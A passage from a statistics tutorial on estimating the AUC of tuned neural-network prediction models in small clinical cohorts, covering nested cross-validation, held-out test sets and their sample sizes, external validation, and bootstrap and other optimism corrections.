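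Nested cross-validation results vary in the same way. Krstajic and colleagues ran it 50 times on 79 chemical compounds, using a penalised logistic regression to predict which ones cross from the blood into the brain. The estimated error rate ranged from about 13% to 23%, depending only on the split. Steinert and colleagues found that the spread over five runs grew as the sample shrank. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect classification, ranged from 0.32 to 0.40 with 515 students, from 0.29 to 0.52 with 50, and from 0.00 to 0.40 with 25.

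Krstajic and colleagues therefore recommend repeating both loops and reporting the mean, minimum and maximum. They used ten folds and repeated each loop 50 times. With the grid of 25 networks, that would take more than six million training runs. Repeating the outer loop stabilizes the reported figure more than repeating the inner loop does. The inner loop needs repeating only if the final search will also use repeated cross-validation, since the two searches must be the same.

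### What the estimate describes

The five outer AUCs come from five different networks, possibly of different sizes, and the final model is a sixth. Nested cross-validation therefore assesses the procedure for building the networks. An average of 0.75 means that networks built this way from 160 similar patients have a true AUC of about 0.75 on average. The final network was trained on 200 patients, so it will probably be slightly better, but chance could still make it better or worse than is typical for the procedure.

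Cross-validation provides little information about that luck. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors and fixed predictor values, the cross-validated error is statistically independent of the fitted model's true error. Cross-validating a second dataset with the same predictor values and new outcomes would be just as informative about that particular model. In their simulations of logistic regression, the two errors were only weakly correlated. Neural networks may behave differently, but investigators shouldn't assume that a high nested AUC means their final network is better than the procedure's average.

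The estimate also depends on the grid. Krstajic and colleagues point out that searches over three and seventeen settings can select the same model but give different nested estimates. A report should describe the grid, the folds, the number of repetitions and the rule for choosing, because the AUC depends on all of them.

### When the outer folds lead to different sizes

One run on the example cohort might produce the following results (the numbers are invented).

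| Outer fold | Chosen network | Best inner AUC | Outer AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 layers of 20 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 1 layer of 50 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| 3 | 4 layers of 100 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2 layers of 20 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 3 layers of 10 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Average | | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The investigators report 0.75. The best inner AUCs, which are validation AUCs, average 0.04 higher, about what the excess formula gives for a search on 160 patients at r = 0.8. This gap is a rough estimate of the selection optimism in their own data, and it is noisy because it comes from one run.

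The outer AUCs range from 0.66 to 0.84. With 12 events in a fold, each AUC has an SE of 0.091, so five equally good networks would typically differ by about this much, and the range isn't evidence that some of the networks are better than others.

The different sizes are not a problem either. Krstajic and colleagues tuned a regression method on 322 compounds with 50 different splits of the same data. The best number of components (combinations of predictors) ranged from 10 to 15, and the most common choice, 13, was selected in only 23 of the 50 splits. With 4,126 compounds and another outcome, the choice ranged from 34 to 60. When many settings perform almost equally well, small changes in the data can change which one is selected. A table of how often each size was selected across all ten repetitions shows readers how little evidence the data provide about size.

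To produce the final model, the investigators rerun the search on all 200 patients and keep the size it selects, even if that size was never selected in an outer fold. Choosing the network from outer fold 1 because it scored 0.84 would again be selecting by luck. Choosing the most frequently selected size would be reasonable, but it isn't the procedure they tested.

### Averaging fold AUCs or pooling predictions

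Step 8 averages the five AUCs. Pooling all 200 outer predictions to calculate one AUC would also compare patients whose probabilities came from different networks. Suppose one network gives two events 0.60 and 0.50 and two non-events 0.40 and 0.30, and another gives two events 0.90 and 0.80 and two non-events 0.70 and 0.65. Each network ranks its own patients perfectly, so the average AUC is 1. In the pooled data, the second network's non-events outrank the first network's events, so the AUC is 12/16 = 0.75.

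Forman and Scholz, in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, found a real case of this with a text classifier. Its AUCs in four folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but the pooled AUC was 80%. The classifier ranked texts well within each fold, but its scores were on a different scale in each. They recommend averaging the fold AUCs unless the researchers want to penalise such differences. Nested cross-validation is especially prone to this problem because the networks chosen in different outer folds can differ in size and weight decay.

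Pooling has a second problem, even when one method with fixed settings makes all the predictions. If an outer fold happens to contain more events than average, the training data for that fold contain fewer, so the model predicts lower risks for the patients in that fold. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, showed that this can substantially lower the AUC when the predictors are weak.

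The effect is worst in leave-one-out cross-validation, where it probably also helped make Varma and Simon's nested error estimates slightly too high. Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-one-out cross-validation, penalization, and differential bias*, illustrate it with 20 patients, 5 of whom had the event, and a predictor unrelated to the outcome. The event rate among the 19 training patients is 21% if the patient left out had the event and 26% if not, so patients with the event tend to receive lower predictions than those without it. The AUC was 0.17 for ordinary logistic regression and 0 for ridge regression, which keeps its predictions close to the training event rate and so is affected more when that rate changes. In a real study of 198 people, 29 with diabetes, leave-one-out gave ridge regression an AUC of 0.468, worse than guessing, while the other validation methods gave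 higher AUCs. Weight decay would make a neural network vulnerable to the same bias.

Giving every fold the same proportion of events almost eliminates this second problem, but it doesn't remove the difference in scales. Averaging the folds' AUCs avoids both problems and loses almost no precision in the example. The average uses only 1,680 of the 8,400 pairs, but its SE by the Hanley-McNeil formula is 0.041, compared with 0.040 for the pooled AUC.

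Averaging AUC across folds becomes difficult when folds contain very few events. In a fold with two events, moving one from the top of the ranking to the bottom changes that fold's AUC by 0.5. A fold with no events has no AUC, and Forman and Scholz warn that some software silently skips such a fold or counts it as zero. If investigators assign 15 events to ten folds at random, each fold has about a one in five chance of containing none. Using five folds with three events each prevents this.

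In *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (2011), Airola and colleagues found in extensive simulations that many standard forms of cross-validation give AUC estimates with a large bias or variance. They proposed leave-pair-out cross-validation, which leaves out one patient with the event and one without, trains on everyone else, and checks whether the model ranks the pair correctly. This is repeated for every such pair, so the two predictions being compared always come from the same model. The resulting estimate was almost unbiased and varied as little as the best alternatives. Smith and colleagues, who devised the method independently, also found it unbiased on their clinical data.

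Its drawback is the amount of computation. The example has 8,400 pairs, and each needs 126 training runs when the whole search is inside the loop, for a total of more than a million. Geroldinger and colleagues also recommend repeated 5-fold cross-validation with averaged AUCs, which is the practical choice for neural networks. Researchers should report which method they used, because software differs. For example, *nestedcv* pools the outer predictions, while Forman and Scholz found that the popular program WEKA pooled in one part of its interface and averaged in another.

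The investigators can add counts across folds without this difficulty. For sensitivity and specificity, they classify each outer fold with its own threshold, then add up the correct and incorrect classifications.

### The margin of error

Nested cross-validation removes the bias from choosing the network's size but leaves most of the uncertainty in the AUC. In the example, an SE of 0.040 gives a 95% interval of about ±0.08 around the nested AUC. This interval is probably too narrow, because each patient's data helped to train the networks that predicted other patients.

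Bates and colleagues found that with 90 cases and 1,000 predictors, intervals that should have missed the true error rate 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10%. In a simulation closer to the running example, with 100 cases and 20 predictors, the intervals missed the true error rate 18% of the time when the predictors were weak and 14% when they were stronger.

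Their solution is also called nested cross-validation, which is confusing, because its second loop chooses nothing. It measures how far the cross-validated error in the training folds is from the error in the fold left out, and uses this to set the width of the interval:

squared error of cross-validation = average squared difference between the two errors − variance of the error in the left-out fold

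With 20 predictors, this made the intervals 1.23 and 1.47 times as wide, and they missed the true value 8% and 5% of the time. Applying the method to the example's whole grid search, with five folds and the 200 repetitions that Bates and colleagues used, would take 630,000 training runs, or about a week at one second each. The method also needs adapting for ranking measures, because they aren't averages over individual patients. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) adapts it for the C-index, the equivalent of the AUC for survival times.

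A simpler option is to widen the usual interval by the factors from the simulation with 20 predictors, which gives about ±0.10 to ±0.12. This range is rough because the factors come from error rates and logistic regression. The margin is larger than the optimism that nesting removes, but that optimism biases every study upward, whereas chance errors partly cancel when readers compare many studies.

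The spread over repeated runs is not a substitute for this interval. Krstajic and colleagues treat their range of 13% to 23% as the range in which the model's true error rate may lie. But all 50 runs used the same 79 compounds, so repetition averages out the effect of how the data were split but not the effect of which compounds were sampled. Even a fixed classifier with an observed error rate of 17% on 79 new compounds would have a 95% interval of about 9% to 25%.

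### When nesting is unnecessary

In *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, Wainer and Cawley (2018) argue that people who only want to pick a good algorithm can usually skip the outer loop. They compared nested cross-validation with ordinary "flat" cross-validation on 115 datasets. For each dataset, they used half the data to tune several algorithms and pick the best, then tested the choice on the other half. The two methods picked the same algorithm 71% of the time when choosing among three strong ones, and 62% of the time when choosing among twelve, including a neural network with one hidden layer. When the methods disagreed, the difference in accuracy was usually too small to matter.

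Wainer and Cawley judged whether a difference was too small to matter by comparing it with the error of the nested estimate itself. That error grows as the sample shrinks, so in small datasets a fairly large difference could count as irrelevant. They also limited their conclusion to algorithms with few settings to tune (theirs had at most three) and were less confident about deep networks.

The flat score is still unsuitable for publication. Wainer and Cawley say that it is biased upwards, and that this is harmless for choosing an algorithm only if the bias is about equal for all the candidates. The bias wasn't quite equal in their own results. Gradient boosting, which had one more setting than its two closest competitors, ranked first on flat scores and third on nested scores. They therefore say that their conclusion doesn't apply to scientists who want to show that one algorithm is better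 than another. Clinical researchers who compare a tuned network with a logistic regression want to show this, and readers will also take their reported AUC at face value.

The outer loop does not affect the final model, whose settings come from the search on all the patients. A team that needs a model but no performance figure can therefore skip the outer loop, as Krstajic and colleagues also say.

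### Common faults

A program can have two loops and still give an inflated AUC.

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Someone selected predictors using all the patients | Every outer fold has exactly the same list of selected predictors |
| Someone balanced the classes before making the folds | The outer folds contain more patients than the cohort |
| One patient's records are in different folds | The same patient identifier appears in an outer fold and its training part |
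| The reported AUC comes from the inner loop | The AUC belongs to one named configuration |
| The reported AUC comes from the best outer fold | It rests on 40 patients and is well above the average |
| The team changed the grid after seeing outer scores | The grid differs from the written plan, or the log contains several nested runs |

Lewis and colleagues demonstrate the first fault with 150 simulated patients and 20,000 predictors that were pure noise. They selected the 100 best predictors using all the patients, then trained a model on two-thirds of the patients and tested it on the rest. The AUC was 0.91. When they moved the selection inside the loop, the AUC was 0.38. The true value was 0.5, so a single estimate can be far off even when the selection is done correctly.

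For the second fault, they simulated 150 patients with 34 events and copied randomly chosen events until both classes had 116 members. When they copied events before making the folds, copies of the same patient ended up in both the training part and the outer fold, and the AUC was 0.97. When they balanced only the training parts, the AUC was 0.83.

Reporting the best outer fold can inflate the AUC more than having no outer loop. In the example, the highest of the five outer-fold AUCs exceeds their average by 1.16 × 0.091 = 0.11, whereas ordinary cross-validation of the grid inflates the AUC by 0.035 to 0.05.

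Changing the grid is harder to detect, because the final program may look correct. If a team tries five grids and reports the highest nested AUC, it is using the outer scores as validation AUCs, so the excess formula applies to them too. With an SE of 0.040 and r = 0.8, the excess would be about 0.02. The team should report every version it ran, or get its final figure from patients whose data it didn't use in any of them.

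Investigators can test their program by shuffling the outcomes among the patients and running everything again. Over 20 shuffles, the nested AUC should average about 0.5, and a clearly higher average means information is leaking somewhere in the program. In the example, this takes 12,600 runs, or three and a half hours. The test can't detect a leak that happened before the program started. For instance, if someone chose the 20 predictors by looking at the real outcomes, the shuffled AUCs will still average about 0.5.

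## Keeping a test set apart, and how large it must be

Scoring the chosen network once on a held-out test set also gives an AUC that selection hasn't inflated, and it takes far less computing than nested cross-validation. In the running example, a 20% test set has 40 patients, 12 of whom had the event, which leaves 160 patients and 48 events for training the networks and choosing among them.

The search doesn't use the test patients, so it can't favour a network that happens to suit them, and the chosen network's test AUC is as likely to be too low as too high. Unlike a nested AUC, the test AUC also measures the performance of one particular network. Investigators who retrain on all 200 patients afterwards lose this advantage because, as Baygin and colleagues point out, nobody has tested the retrained network.

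### Using the test patients more than once

All this holds only if the team scores a single network on the test set. Suppose it scores five finalists on the 40 test patients and reports the best result. If the five are equally good and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the excess formula gives an average overstatement of 0.05. This is worse than the overstatement of 0.035 from ordinary cross-validation of the whole grid of 25.

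*MS-MLB* (Simson, Dutta and Bui, 2026), a benchmark for recognising multiple sclerosis from blood RNA, held out 29 of 144 people, tuned eight kinds of model on the others, and ranked all eight on the 29. Gradient boosting came first, with an AUC of 0.989. A support vector machine had the highest overall score in nested cross-validation on the other 115 people, but came sixth on the held-out people. If all eight models had a true AUC of 0.92 and the correlation between models were 0.8, the highest AUC on a test set of this size would be about 0.03 too high. Readers can allow for this because the paper reports all eight results. They could not tell that the winner had been chosen on the test set if a paper gave only its AUC and called the test set untouched.

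Revising the grid after a poor test result does the same harm as revising it after seeing outer-fold scores. Suppose the first network scores 0.68 on the test set, and the team adds wider layers, repeats the search on the same 160 patients and gets 0.74. If two versions are equally good and the team always keeps the higher-scoring one, the reported AUC is 0.02 too high on average. With ten versions, the average excess is 0.06. Baygin and colleagues describe rising test performance from one version of the analysis to the next, without a matching gain in independent data, as a warning sign. *Towards Launching AI Algorithms for Cellular Pathology into Clinical & Pharmaceutical Orbits* (2021) recommends testing on additional unseen data after any such retuning. The same problem can arise after a model's release, when developers update it with new data and retest it on the original test set. *Test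 data reuse for evaluation of adaptive machine learning algorithms* (Gossmann, Sahiner and Pezeshk, 2018) studies this problem in medical imaging.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proposes a method for reusing a test set safely. The analyst can access the held-out data only through software, which reports the held-out score with random noise added, and only when that score differs clearly from the training score. The method needs a large held-out set, so it doesn't help with only 12 events.

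The most damaging practice is to split the cohort at random several times and report the split with the best test AUC. When finalist models are scored on one test set, their AUCs tend to err in the same direction because the patients are the same. But two random test sets of 40 from the same 200 patients have only about eight patients in common, so the correlation between their AUCs is only about 0.2, and the best AUC from ten splits exceeds the average by 0.12.

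| What the team reports, with 40 test patients and a true AUC of 0.75 | Average excess |
|---|---|
| One network, scored once | 0 |
| The better of two versions | 0.02 |
| The best of five finalists | 0.05 |
| The best of ten versions | 0.06 |
| The best of ten random splits | 0.12 |

Real data support the last figure. In *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size*, An, Park and colleagues (2021) split the brain scans of 258 patients 1,000 times. Each time, they trained a penalised regression on 70% of the patients to tell low-grade from high-grade meningiomas. The test AUC had a standard deviation of 0.045 across splits, compared with 0.047 predicted by the calculation behind the table. When they kept only half the patients, the standard deviation was 0.073, compared with a predicted 0.076. On the full dataset, the same method gave a test AUC of 0.667 with one split and 0.911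 with another.

### How precise a test AUC is

Even a test set used correctly may be too small to give a useful estimate. With 12 events and a true AUC of 0.75, the Hanley-McNeil formula gives a standard error of 0.091, so the 95% interval is about ±0.18. An observed AUC of 0.75 would be compatible with a true AUC anywhere from 0.57, barely better than chance, to 0.93.

| Test patients (30% events) | Events | SE | 95% interval |
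|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 12 | 0.091 | ±0.18 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.057 | ±0.11 |
| 200 | 60 | 0.040 | ±0.08 |
| 333 | 100 | 0.031 | ±0.06 |
| 517 | 155 | 0.025 | ±0.05 |
| 1,667 | 500 | 0.014 | ±0.03 |

A standard error of 0.025 requires about 520 test patients, more than twice the entire cohort. A study that sets aside 20% of its patients for testing would need about 2,600 patients in total.

Published guidance gives almost the same number of events as the table. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) calculate the sample size needed to validate a model that predicts deterioration in patients admitted with covid-19. For an expected AUC of 0.77 and a 95% interval 0.1 wide (±0.05), the study needs 347 patients, including 149 with the event. It needs fewer patients than the table shows because 43% of the covid-19 patients deteriorated.

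Estimating AUC precisely takes fewer patients than estimating some other measures. Riley and colleagues calculate that a calibration slope interval 0.3 wide requires 949 patients and 408 events, and they recommend planning for the measure that needs the most patients. They are wary of the common rule of thumb that 100 events and 100 non-events are enough. In *External validation of clinical prediction models*, Snell, Archer and colleagues (2021) ran simulations for a deep vein thrombosis model. With 100 events, the AUC interval was only 0.09 wide on average, but the calibration slope interval was 0.46 wide, so a slope of 1 could easily be estimated as 0.8 or 1.2.

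Showing that a model's AUC exceeds some minimum takes even more patients. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* (Pavlou, Qu and colleagues, 2021) also covers this aim. By the formula used here, a test set needs roughly 300 events, which gives an SE of about 0.018, to have an 80% chance of showing that a network with a true AUC of 0.75 has an AUC above 0.70.

### Should a small cohort be split at all?

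Steyerberg (2018), in *Validation in prediction research*, argues that researchers should abandon random splitting. Splitting a small cohort leaves too few patients for the test, and in a very large cohort there is so little overfitting that testing on separate patients adds no new information. One example is a leukaemia study that developed a model on 44 patients and tested it on 10. The model perfectly separated the three patients who relapsed from the other seven. In simulations of a test that small, a model with a true AUC of 0.8 achieved perfect separation 15% of the time and did worse than chance 5% of the time.

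Splitting also weakens the model, because it leaves fewer patients to fit it. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, repeatedly drew small samples from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients, fitted a regression to 70% of each sample and tested it on the other 30%. In samples of 200, the test AUCs varied widely, so any single split gave an imprecise estimate. On average they were well below 0.815, the AUC of a model fitted to the whole trial. They were lower because a regression with 14 predictors, ten of them noise, performs worse when it is fitted to only 140 patients, not because the test sets were biased.

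Eertink, Heymans and colleagues (2022), in *External validation*, simulated 500 lymphoma patients and found an AUC of 0.71 ± 0.06 by 5-fold cross-validation and 0.70 ± 0.07 with a holdout set of 100. These similar spreads probably understate the advantage of cross-validation, because the 0.06 appears to be the spread of single folds, which also have 100 patients each, and the average of five folds should vary much less. With a simulated test set of 500 patients, the spread was 0.03. Eertink and colleagues prefer repeated cross-validation for small datasets. They caution that their comparison applies to a fixed model, so it provides no evidence about selection optimism.

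In the running example, the imprecision of the test set matters more than the bias it removes. The ordinary cross-validated AUC of the winning network is 0.035 too high on average and has an SE of about 0.040, so its typical error (the root mean square) is about 0.05. If both figures are 50% larger, as the experiments suggested, the typical error is 0.08. The unbiased AUC from 12 test events has a typical error of 0.09. In a single study, the inflated AUC would therefore usually be closer to the truth than the unbiased one, although across many studies it would tend to be too high. Nested cross-validation is better than either because it removes the bias and still uses all 60 events.

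The argument for splitting is more practical than statistical. Steyerberg grants that a split is simple and gives an unbiased result, and Baygin and colleagues say it leaves a simple audit trail. A reviewer can recalculate a test AUC from a file of 40 predictions and 40 outcomes, but has to read the program before trusting an AUC from nested cross-validation, and many such programs are wrong. *Clinical prediction models in psychiatry*, a systematic review, judged that only 25 of 110 cross-validated models had either repeated all selection and tuning inside the folds or fixed the predictors in advance, which made this unnecessary. The review also rated random splitting as inadequate, and 84 of the 233 internally validated models had used it.

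A locked test set also protects against bias from human decisions that nested cross-validation can't repeat in its outer loop. For example, a clinician may have suggested dropping a predictor after looking at plots of all 200 patients, or the team may have settled on the grid after months of informal trials. The AUC from nested cross-validation may then still be too high, whereas patients whose outcomes the team has never seen give an unbiased AUC whatever happened during development. The protection is strongest if someone outside the team keeps the outcomes, receives one file of predictions and returns one AUC. A random split that the team makes and stores itself gives much less protection, because nothing prevents a second look or a second split.

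Splitting is therefore the wrong choice when events are few and the team can program its whole procedure. A split makes sense when the test set would have at least 100 events, and either the team can't reproduce some of its choices or training takes too long to repeat. Collins and colleagues accept a split for slow training, provided that both parts are very large. Steyerberg's argument that a large cohort makes a separate test set redundant is weaker for neural networks, because he has in mind models with fewer than 100 predictors, fitted to more than 100,000 events. The largest network in the example grid has 165,201 weights and could overfit a cohort of several thousand patients.

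### Patients from another hospital or a later period

A random test set comes from the same hospital and the same years as the training patients, so it can't show whether the network works elsewhere. External validation tests a finished network on patients from a different source, and temporal validation tests it on patients from a different period. Either can reveal that a network depends on one laboratory's equipment or on a treatment that doctors have since abandoned. Testing on patients who arrive after the team has frozen its network also ensures that nobody used their data during development.

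Splitting an existing cohort by date is less useful. Collins and colleagues point out that investigators must either train on the older patients, which may produce an out-of-date model, or test on them, which shows how the model would have performed in the past. With data from several hospitals, they recommend internal-external cross-validation, which leaves out one hospital or region at a time and trains on the others. For the covid-19 deterioration model described above, this gave AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77 across nine regions with 74,944 patients in total. A study with three hospitals can use the same method, but three results give a poor estimate of how the model would perform at other hospitals.

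The AUC can fall at another hospital even if the search did not inflate the original estimate. The AUC depends partly on how much the patients differ from one another, because similar patients are harder to rank. Eertink and colleagues applied their lymphoma model to simulated groups with different mixes of disease stage, while keeping the rule linking predicted risk to outcome the same. The AUC was 0.70 with the original mix, 0.72 when all patients had stage 4 disease, and 0.59 when all had stage 2. The model was the same in every group, so selection did not cause these differences. Different equipment, missing data or a different definition of the outcome can also change the AUC.

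The AUC can also rise when a model is tested at another clinic. The systematic review *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* includes a study of eye tumours in which it rose from 0.864 in internal testing to 0.931 at another clinic, possibly because tumours there became malignant at a different rate. The internal AUC may still be inflated in such cases, since patients who are easier to classify can raise the external AUC enough to mask the inflation.

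To separate selection optimism from differences between the hospitals, the investigators also need an unbiased estimate of the AUC in the original population. Suppose the selected network has a validation AUC of 0.79, the nested AUC is 0.75, and the AUC in 517 patients at a second hospital is 0.69. Of the total fall of 0.10, the first 0.04 estimates selection optimism, and the other 0.06 reflects differences between the hospitals, plus chance. The difference between the nested and external AUCs has a 95% interval of about ±0.09, mostly because the original cohort is small, so chance alone could explain the 0.06.

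### Choosing by the number of events

The thresholds below are judgements based on the precision table. They are numbers of events in the whole cohort, assuming that about 30% of patients have the outcome.

| Events in the cohort | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 300 | Nested cross-validation on all patients | A test set with 100 events would take more than a third of the cohort |
| 300 to 750 | Nested cross-validation on all patients, or both methods if the team can't program all its choices | A test set with 100 events is affordable but still gives only ±0.06 |
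| More than 750 | A 20% test set, scored once | It has at least 150 events and gives about ±0.05 |
| Any number, plus at least 100 events in later or outside patients | Both: nested cross-validation on the original cohort, then one score on the new patients | The two AUCs together separate optimism from a change of population |

A team that uses both a separate test set and nested cross-validation on one cohort sets the test patients aside first, runs nested cross-validation on the rest, freezes the network and then scores it once on the test patients. It reports both AUCs with their confidence intervals, since publishing only the higher one would be another form of selection. If the main aim is to check the predicted risks rather than how well the network ranks patients, the test set should have about 400 events instead of 100 to 150.

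The investigators in the running example have 60 events, so they should use nested cross-validation and no separate test set. If they have already put 40 patients aside but haven't evaluated any model on them, they can return those patients to the cohort and run nested cross-validation on all 200.

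## Correcting the estimate without a second loop

Nested cross-validation is slow if training one network takes hours, and impossible if only a finished study's predictions remain. Several methods instead estimate the selection optimism from the results of the ordinary search and subtract it. Two others, bootstrap optimism correction and the shuffled-label check, also need no second loop, but in the running example they take more training than nested cross-validation.

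### Resampling the stored predictions

Cross-validation produces the table of predictions described earlier for estimating r, with a row for each of the 200 patients and a column for each of the 25 configurations. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and Borboudakis (2018), in *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation*, use this table in a method they call bootstrap bias-corrected cross-validation (BBC-CV):

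1. Draw 200 patients at random with replacement, taking whole rows of the table.
2. Calculate every configuration's AUC on the drawn patients and note the winner.
3. Calculate the winner's AUC on the patients who were not drawn, about 74 of the 200.
4. Repeat this about 1,000 times and average the AUCs from step 3.

The final model is still the one the original search chose. No step trains a network, so the correction takes seconds or minutes.

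A table with four events (E1 to E4), four non-events (N1 to N4) and three configurations is small enough to work by hand.

| Patient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| E2 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.85 |
| E3 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| E4 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| N1 | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| N2 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| N3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| N4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| AUC | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.81 |

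Configuration B wins because it orders 15 of the 16 pairs correctly. Three resamples, each with four events and four non-events, might turn out as follows.

| Patients drawn | A | B | C | Winner | Left out | Winner's AUC on those left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1, E1, E3, E4, N1, N1, N3, N3 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.38 | B | E2, N2, N4 | 0.50 |
| E2, E2, E4, E4, N1, N1, N2, N2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | C | E1, E3, N3, N4 | 0.50 |
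| E1, E2, E2, E3, N1, N3, N4, N4 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.81 | B | E4, N2 | 1.00 |

The last column averages 0.67, compared with B's original 0.94. Eight patients and three resamples are far too few for a real estimate, but the second row shows how the method works. C's three mistakes all involve E1 or E3. That draw happened to leave both out, so C had a perfect AUC and was selected, but its AUC fell when it ranked them.

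The corrected AUC is slightly too low on average. A resample of 200 patients contains about 126 different ones, some of them several times, and choosing the best configuration from it is about as reliable as choosing from 100 patients. Wrong choices are therefore more common in the resamples than in the real search. For two networks with true AUCs of 0.75 and 0.72 and r = 0.8, the chance of a wrong choice rises from 12% to 20%, so the corrected AUC is too low by less than 0.003.

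Tsamardinos and colleagues compared BBC-CV with nested cross-validation in 196 simulated settings, each repeated 500 times, with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 configurations. The winner's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 percentage points too high. Nested cross-validation was almost unbiased, while BBC-CV underestimated accuracy by 1.3 points on average and 3.4 points at worst, with 20 cases. According to the paper's abstract, BBC-CV is less biased than nested cross-validation, but these figures show slightly more bias. The simulated configurations made errors independently, so the uncorrected bias was larger than a grid of similar networks would produce.

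They also drew samples of 20 to 500 cases from nine real datasets and searched 610 configurations by AUC. BBC-CV and nested cross-validation both had low bias, though BBC-CV's estimates were usually a little too low and nested cross-validation's were about 0.03 too high in samples of 40 cases from two of the datasets. With 500 cases, even the uncorrected AUC had little bias. These searches covered random forests, support vector machines and penalised regressions, but no neural networks. For neural networks, Schneider and colleagues' results gave a gap of about 0.05 at 500 cases.

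The middle 95% of the resampled AUCs can also be used as a confidence interval. It tends to be too wide, because each AUC comes from only the 37% of patients left out. In the example it would be about ±0.10, compared with ±0.08 from the Hanley-McNeil formula. The extra width is useful here because the formula's interval is probably too narrow for cross-validated results.

Paraschakis, Castellani and colleagues tested such intervals on 11 public datasets in *Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024). They drew 50 or 500 cases 100 times, searched 766 configurations, and calculated a lower limit that the true AUC should exceed 95% of the time. With BBC-CV, the true AUC exceeded the limit 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. When they bootstrapped only the winning configuration's predictions and ignored the selection, it exceeded the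 limit only 28% to 44% of the time with 50 cases and 59% to 90% with 500. Three of the four authors, including Tsamardinos, work for the company behind JADBio, the commercial software that ran these searches. Their code is public, so others can check the results.

### What the stored table must contain

BBC-CV needs the predictions of every configuration the team tried. If only the winner's predictions are available, the same configuration wins in every resample, and the method returns its validation AUC uncorrected. Omitting configurations that someone tried informally and deleted leaves some of the inflation in the estimate.

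The correction also can't repair predictions already biased by leakage or by early stopping on the patients being predicted. For early stopping, the team can store each epoch's predictions as a separate column, so that every resample also repeats the choice of epoch.

Tsamardinos and colleagues pool the predictions from all folds. But networks from different folds may score patients on different scales, so it is safer to calculate the AUC within each fold, using that fold's drawn or left-out patients, and average the five results. Paraschakis and colleagues offer a faster version that resamples whole folds instead of patients, but five folds are too few for it to work well.

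If the team repeats cross-validation with new folds, it must draw or leave out all of a patient's predictions together. In Tsamardinos and colleagues' experiments with 40 or more cases, ten repetitions gave final models that were as good or better. The team must also fix the list of configurations in advance. Paraschakis and colleagues caution that the method's justification doesn't extend to searches that use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

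### Comparing the winner with the best in each fold

Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation*, proposed an even simpler correction, which needs only each configuration's score in each fold. For AUC, it is

correction = average over folds of (highest AUC in the fold − overall winner's AUC in the fold)

corrected AUC = overall winner's average AUC − correction

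The amount by which the best setting in each fold beats the overall best setting in that fold indicates how much luck can inflate the reported performance. In an example with gene measurements, Tibshirani and Tibshirani tuned a classifier on half of 128 tissue samples and tested it on the other half. The lowest cross-validated error rate was 4.7%, and adding the correction of 2.7 points raised it to 7.4%, compared with a test error of 8%. Over 100 random splits, the corrected error rate averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

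The size of the correction depends on the number of folds. Suppose all configurations are equally good and the normal model behind the excess formula holds. With K equal folds, a single fold's AUC has √K times the SE of the average over all folds, so the best AUC in a fold is too high by √K times the selection optimism. The overall winner's average is already too high by the optimism itself. The correction is therefore

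(√K − 1) × selection optimism

This correction is exactly right for four folds, 24% too large for five, and more than twice as large as it should be for ten. In the running example, the correction would be 0.043, but the optimism is 0.035.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani's simulations show the same pattern. With 40 samples of pure noise, the lowest error rate for nearest neighbours was 7.0 points too low. The correction added 14.7 points with ten folds (2.1 times the bias) and 9.4 points with five (1.3 times). Tibshirani and Tibshirani suggest that folds of only four samples may make such flexible classifiers behave erratically. The corrected error rate was much closer to the true rate for some other classifiers, including shrunken centroids, where it was 51.1%.

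Real differences between the networks make the over-correction worse. For the two networks with true AUCs of 0.75 and 0.72, five-fold cross-validation has an optimism of 0.005, but the correction averages about 0.010. This happens because the better network usually has the higher AUC overall, but the other often scores higher in a small fold by chance.

The method can also correct too little, because no score in a fold can exceed 100%. If the winner's cross-validated accuracy is 90%, the correction can't be more than 10 points, however optimistic that figure is. This may explain why Tsamardinos and colleagues found that the method under-corrected in simulated samples of 20 and 40 but over-corrected in samples of 500 or more.

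AUC is especially vulnerable to small folds. If 40 patients with 12 events are divided into ten folds, a typical fold has one event and three non-events, so without ties a network's AUC in that fold can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. At least one of 25 networks will usually score 1 in each fold. The correction then lowers a winner's average AUC of 0.80 by about 0.20, to 0.60, whatever its true AUC.

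### Weighting each configuration by its chance of winning

Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix (2011), in *Correcting the optimally selected resampling-based error rate*, replace the winner's error rate with a weighted average over all configurations:

corrected error rate = sum over configurations of (probability of winning × estimated error rate)

This method estimates the probability that each configuration has the lowest error rate from a multivariate normal distribution, using the configurations' observed error rates and estimates of their variances and correlations. The corrected error rate always lies between the lowest and highest observed rates, which neither nested cross-validation nor the Tibshirani method guarantees. Estimating the variances requires repeated random splits instead of cross-validation folds.

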